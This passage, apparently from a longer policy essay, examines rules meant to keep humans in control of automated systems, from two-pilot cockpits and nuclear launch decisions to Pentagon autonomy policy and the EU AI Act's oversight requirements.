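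Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots on a flight. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other collapses. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from a federation of transport unions, brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the campaign. One of the federation's leaders called the manufacturers' proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions are also protecting their members' jobs, but that doesn't make their safety arguments wrong.

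Rutten and colleagues examined whether a lone pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. They drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate it. Three of the problems they found were:

- **Collapse:** A simulation study suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Sensors are not yet as reliable.
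- **Mistakes:** In one simulated flight, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.
- **Waking up:** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred a newly woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants had difficulty following it.

Pilots thought the waiting period especially unrealistic when the captain was the one asleep. A captain who wakes to an emergency will want to take charge just when she is least fit to do so. Her wish for control would undermine a rule meant to make the flight safer.

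The study did not prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support handovers between pilots, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. If regulators had needed proof of danger to stop the change, airlines might have been able to go ahead. But the two-pilot rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot.

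Limits on pilots' working hours also weaken the financial case for smaller crews. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not relax these limits, so they expected no real savings. Airlines would have to pay for new automation and training without getting longer shifts out of each crew.

EASA has since turned to developing better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It has not ruled out smaller crews in the longer term, if the technology first proves useful in ordinary flights. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of which concerns smaller crews.

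American regulators have been less consistent about letting one pilot fly some business jets. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that allowed this on certain Cessna Citations, citing "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Less than a month later, the agency's administrator supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

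Pilots and London's floor traders both wanted to keep their roles, but so far only the pilots have. Each London trader could take their orders to Frankfurt, but no European airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot, because the two-pilot rule binds them all. The pilots' wish alone was not enough, because manufacturers and some airlines wanted the opposite, and airlines decide whom to employ.

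The rule doesn't guarantee that the two people in the cockpit are alert. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, surveyed some 7,200 pilots, and more than three quarters reported brief lapses into sleep, according to Daleo's *Survey: 3 in 4 European Pilots Report Sleeping on Duty* (2026). Unions can cite this as a reason to reduce fatigue, while manufacturers could reply that planned sleep in a bunk is better than unplanned sleep at the controls.

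### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022, France, Britain and the United States jointly stated that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control these weapons. Neither commitment is a treaty or provides for inspections.

American law does little to keep people in nuclear decisions. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attached no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

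Leaders have strong reasons to keep these promises anyway. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that leaders want to avoid limiting their own choices in a crisis and that armed forces like full control over weapons of mass destruction. Leaders also have reason to fear a machine's mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so.

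Leaders would probably want to keep this decision even if there were no agreements, so their keeping it doesn't show that the agreements work. A better test is a state whose leaders fear they won't live long enough to decide.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order.

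Perimeter is a hard case for the reassurance that leaders' wish for control will keep humans in the loop, because that wish was a reason to automate. A leader killed in the first minutes of a war can't order retaliation, so he can control whether it happens only by arranging it in advance. If he trusts the arrangement, he also has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, which could give him more time to think. In the usual account, local commanders still had a part in the launch, but no living leader would have given the order at the time.

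Horowitz hypothesizes that states are less likely to automate nuclear systems dangerously when they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. Suppose, for example, that leaders think there is a 1% chance of a surprise attack this year, and that an automatic system would guarantee retaliation but has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake.

| Chance of being able to retaliate without the system | Chance of needing the system this year | Compared with the chance of a mistaken launch |
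|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 0.05% | Half as likely |
| 40% | 0.6% | Six times as likely |

A mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, so even the less confident state might be foolish to build the system, though its leaders would be more tempted to.

Horowitz stresses that there is almost no evidence yet, but some of what is known fits the hypothesis. The United States, which has reliable means of retaliation, chose to keep a crew on its B-21 bomber. Russia relies more on its nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, and it has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be more tempted to automate.

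He also suggests that Russia and North Korea might automate because autocrats distrust their own officers, who could disobey an order to launch. Automation would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapon, giving the ruler more control. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so we can't tell from the two countries' choices alone which is right.

Horowitz suggests an agreement to keep humans in control of launches. He expects the states least sure they could retaliate to be the least willing to sign. If he is right, the agreement would mostly bind governments that already want to keep control of the decision, though it might still help by making them less afraid of each other's machines.

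### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Klare (2019) notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. The 2023 version kept that standard. It also requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

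The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, don't need the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

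Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and that it isn't what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions. Separate guidance on the use of force, tied to the law of war, requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. A person remains responsible for meeting these duties whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or a drone that chooses its own target.

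Schneider asked what such rules are worth if a defense secretary tells commanders to ignore them and nobody independent is left to investigate. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be the Pentagon not following the law, rather than AI. That is a fair point about autonomous weapons, but he concedes that if leaders are free to ignore a rule, it can't make them keep humans in control.

The directive became part of a public argument in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of the company's models. Anthropic objected to their use in fully autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz, it thought large language models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but it did not oppose the weapons in principle. As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking to use the models this way. Schneider thought a disagreement about domestic surveillance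 had done more to cause the break.

Horowitz still described the directive as the Pentagon's policy in March 2026, during the dispute. But the Pentagon wrote the directive for itself, and later leaders could rewrite it without asking Congress. Competition could give them a reason to do so. Klare cites a 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service that, despite insisting on a human in the loop, the United States might be pushed toward fully autonomous weapons if its enemies had comparable ones.

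Anthropic was trying to set a limit through the terms for supplying its models. A supplier can restrain a government this way only while the government needs that supplier or chooses to accept its terms. A rival could offer a similar model without the restriction.

### Two European rules

EU laws require human oversight at some private companies. The AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score credit applicants. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, except most small ones.

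| | AI Act, Article 14 | Digital Services Act, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What people oversee | A high-risk AI system while it is in use | Users' complaints about moderation decisions |
| What the law requires | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Decisions under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone |
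| Must a person approve each decision? | Usually not | No, and nobody has to look at a removal unless the user complains |
| Start date | December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring | February 2024 |

Article 14 goes further for software that identifies people remotely, for example from a camera image. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can therefore require a human in the loop, but for lending they required only that people be able to intervene.

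The obligations for credit scoring were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the delayed duties and explains that the EU wanted technical standards and national authorities to be ready first. The delay may make the rule work better. Until then, a bank that wants its loan officers to have real authority has to arrange that without Article 14.

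Article 20 already applies, but it covers only the few decisions that users complain about. At YouTube's appeal rate in spring 2020, more than 97% of automated removals would fall outside the rule. The article also sets no minimum time for a person to review a complaint, so a platform could give reviewers a recommended answer and a few seconds to accept it.

### Overseers who can't do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell which is which. The policies can also give officials an excuse to use a faulty algorithm, since a human is supposedly there to catch its mistakes.

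Article 14 is meant to address part of this criticism by requiring providers to design their systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's experiment with students suggests that this awareness helps only a little.

Human review can still improve some decisions, and Green's evidence doesn't rule this out. YouTube brought reviewers back in 2020 because they made better decisions than its software did. Whether people help depends on the task, how good the machine is and how the organization arranges the work, so lawmakers can't ensure better decisions just by requiring a human everywhere.

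Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. It should also have to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public or its representatives should be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. EASA's study of smaller crews similarly put pilots in simulators to find out what the second pilot contributes, instead of assuming that a second person must help. A bank could plant errors to test whether its loan officers catch them.

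### Overseers who take the blame

Another problem, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France 447, after which public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had helped to confuse them. The Patriot officer for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown was in a similar position.

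A civilian case shows how differently the law can treat an operator and her employer. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one, and needed no regulator's permission. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

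The operator was responsible for watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But an employer that can expect the operator to take most of the blame has a reason to keep a person in the seat and little reason to help that person pay attention. Liability could then keep people in the loop whether or not anyone wishes to keep control.

Liability could have the opposite effect if the company had to pay for the harm whatever its operator did. The company would then gain nothing in court from having someone to blame. It would keep an operator only if she prevented enough accidents to justify her wages, and it would have a reason to give her good alarms, regular breaks and perhaps a colleague. This kind of liability favors useful overseers, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will keep any.

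### Time, information and the power to refuse

Most of these rules do more to keep a person present than to give that person what she needs to decide. An inspector can easily check presence by counting the pilots in a cockpit, but he would have to watch many decisions to learn whether a loan officer ever thinks before she approves a loan.

Keeping humans in the loop can conflict with giving them time to decide. A president who has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons may have only minutes after a warning. Horowitz points out that AI could detect a launch faster and so give the president longer to think. A government that banned AI from its warning systems to protect human control could therefore leave its leader with less control. But if the watch officers came to trust the AI completely, they might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

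Article 14 of the AI Act does better than most on information and the power to refuse. Related provisions require the organization using a high-risk system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. That would help a loan officer whose manager expects her to accept every score. But the article sets no minimum time for a decision. An officer who has to handle 500 applications in a seven-hour day has about 50 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but would have to prove it case by case.

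A limit on workload would be easier to enforce. Aviation rules already limit how long pilots may work, partly to keep them fit to make decisions. A similar rule for lending could cap how many applications one officer may approve in a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the cap would be 42 for a seven-hour day, and the bank with 500 applications would need 12 officers instead of one. A bank that objected to paying them could ask lawmakers to let the program decide alone, and the lawmakers would then have to decide openly whether a human decision was worth the cost.
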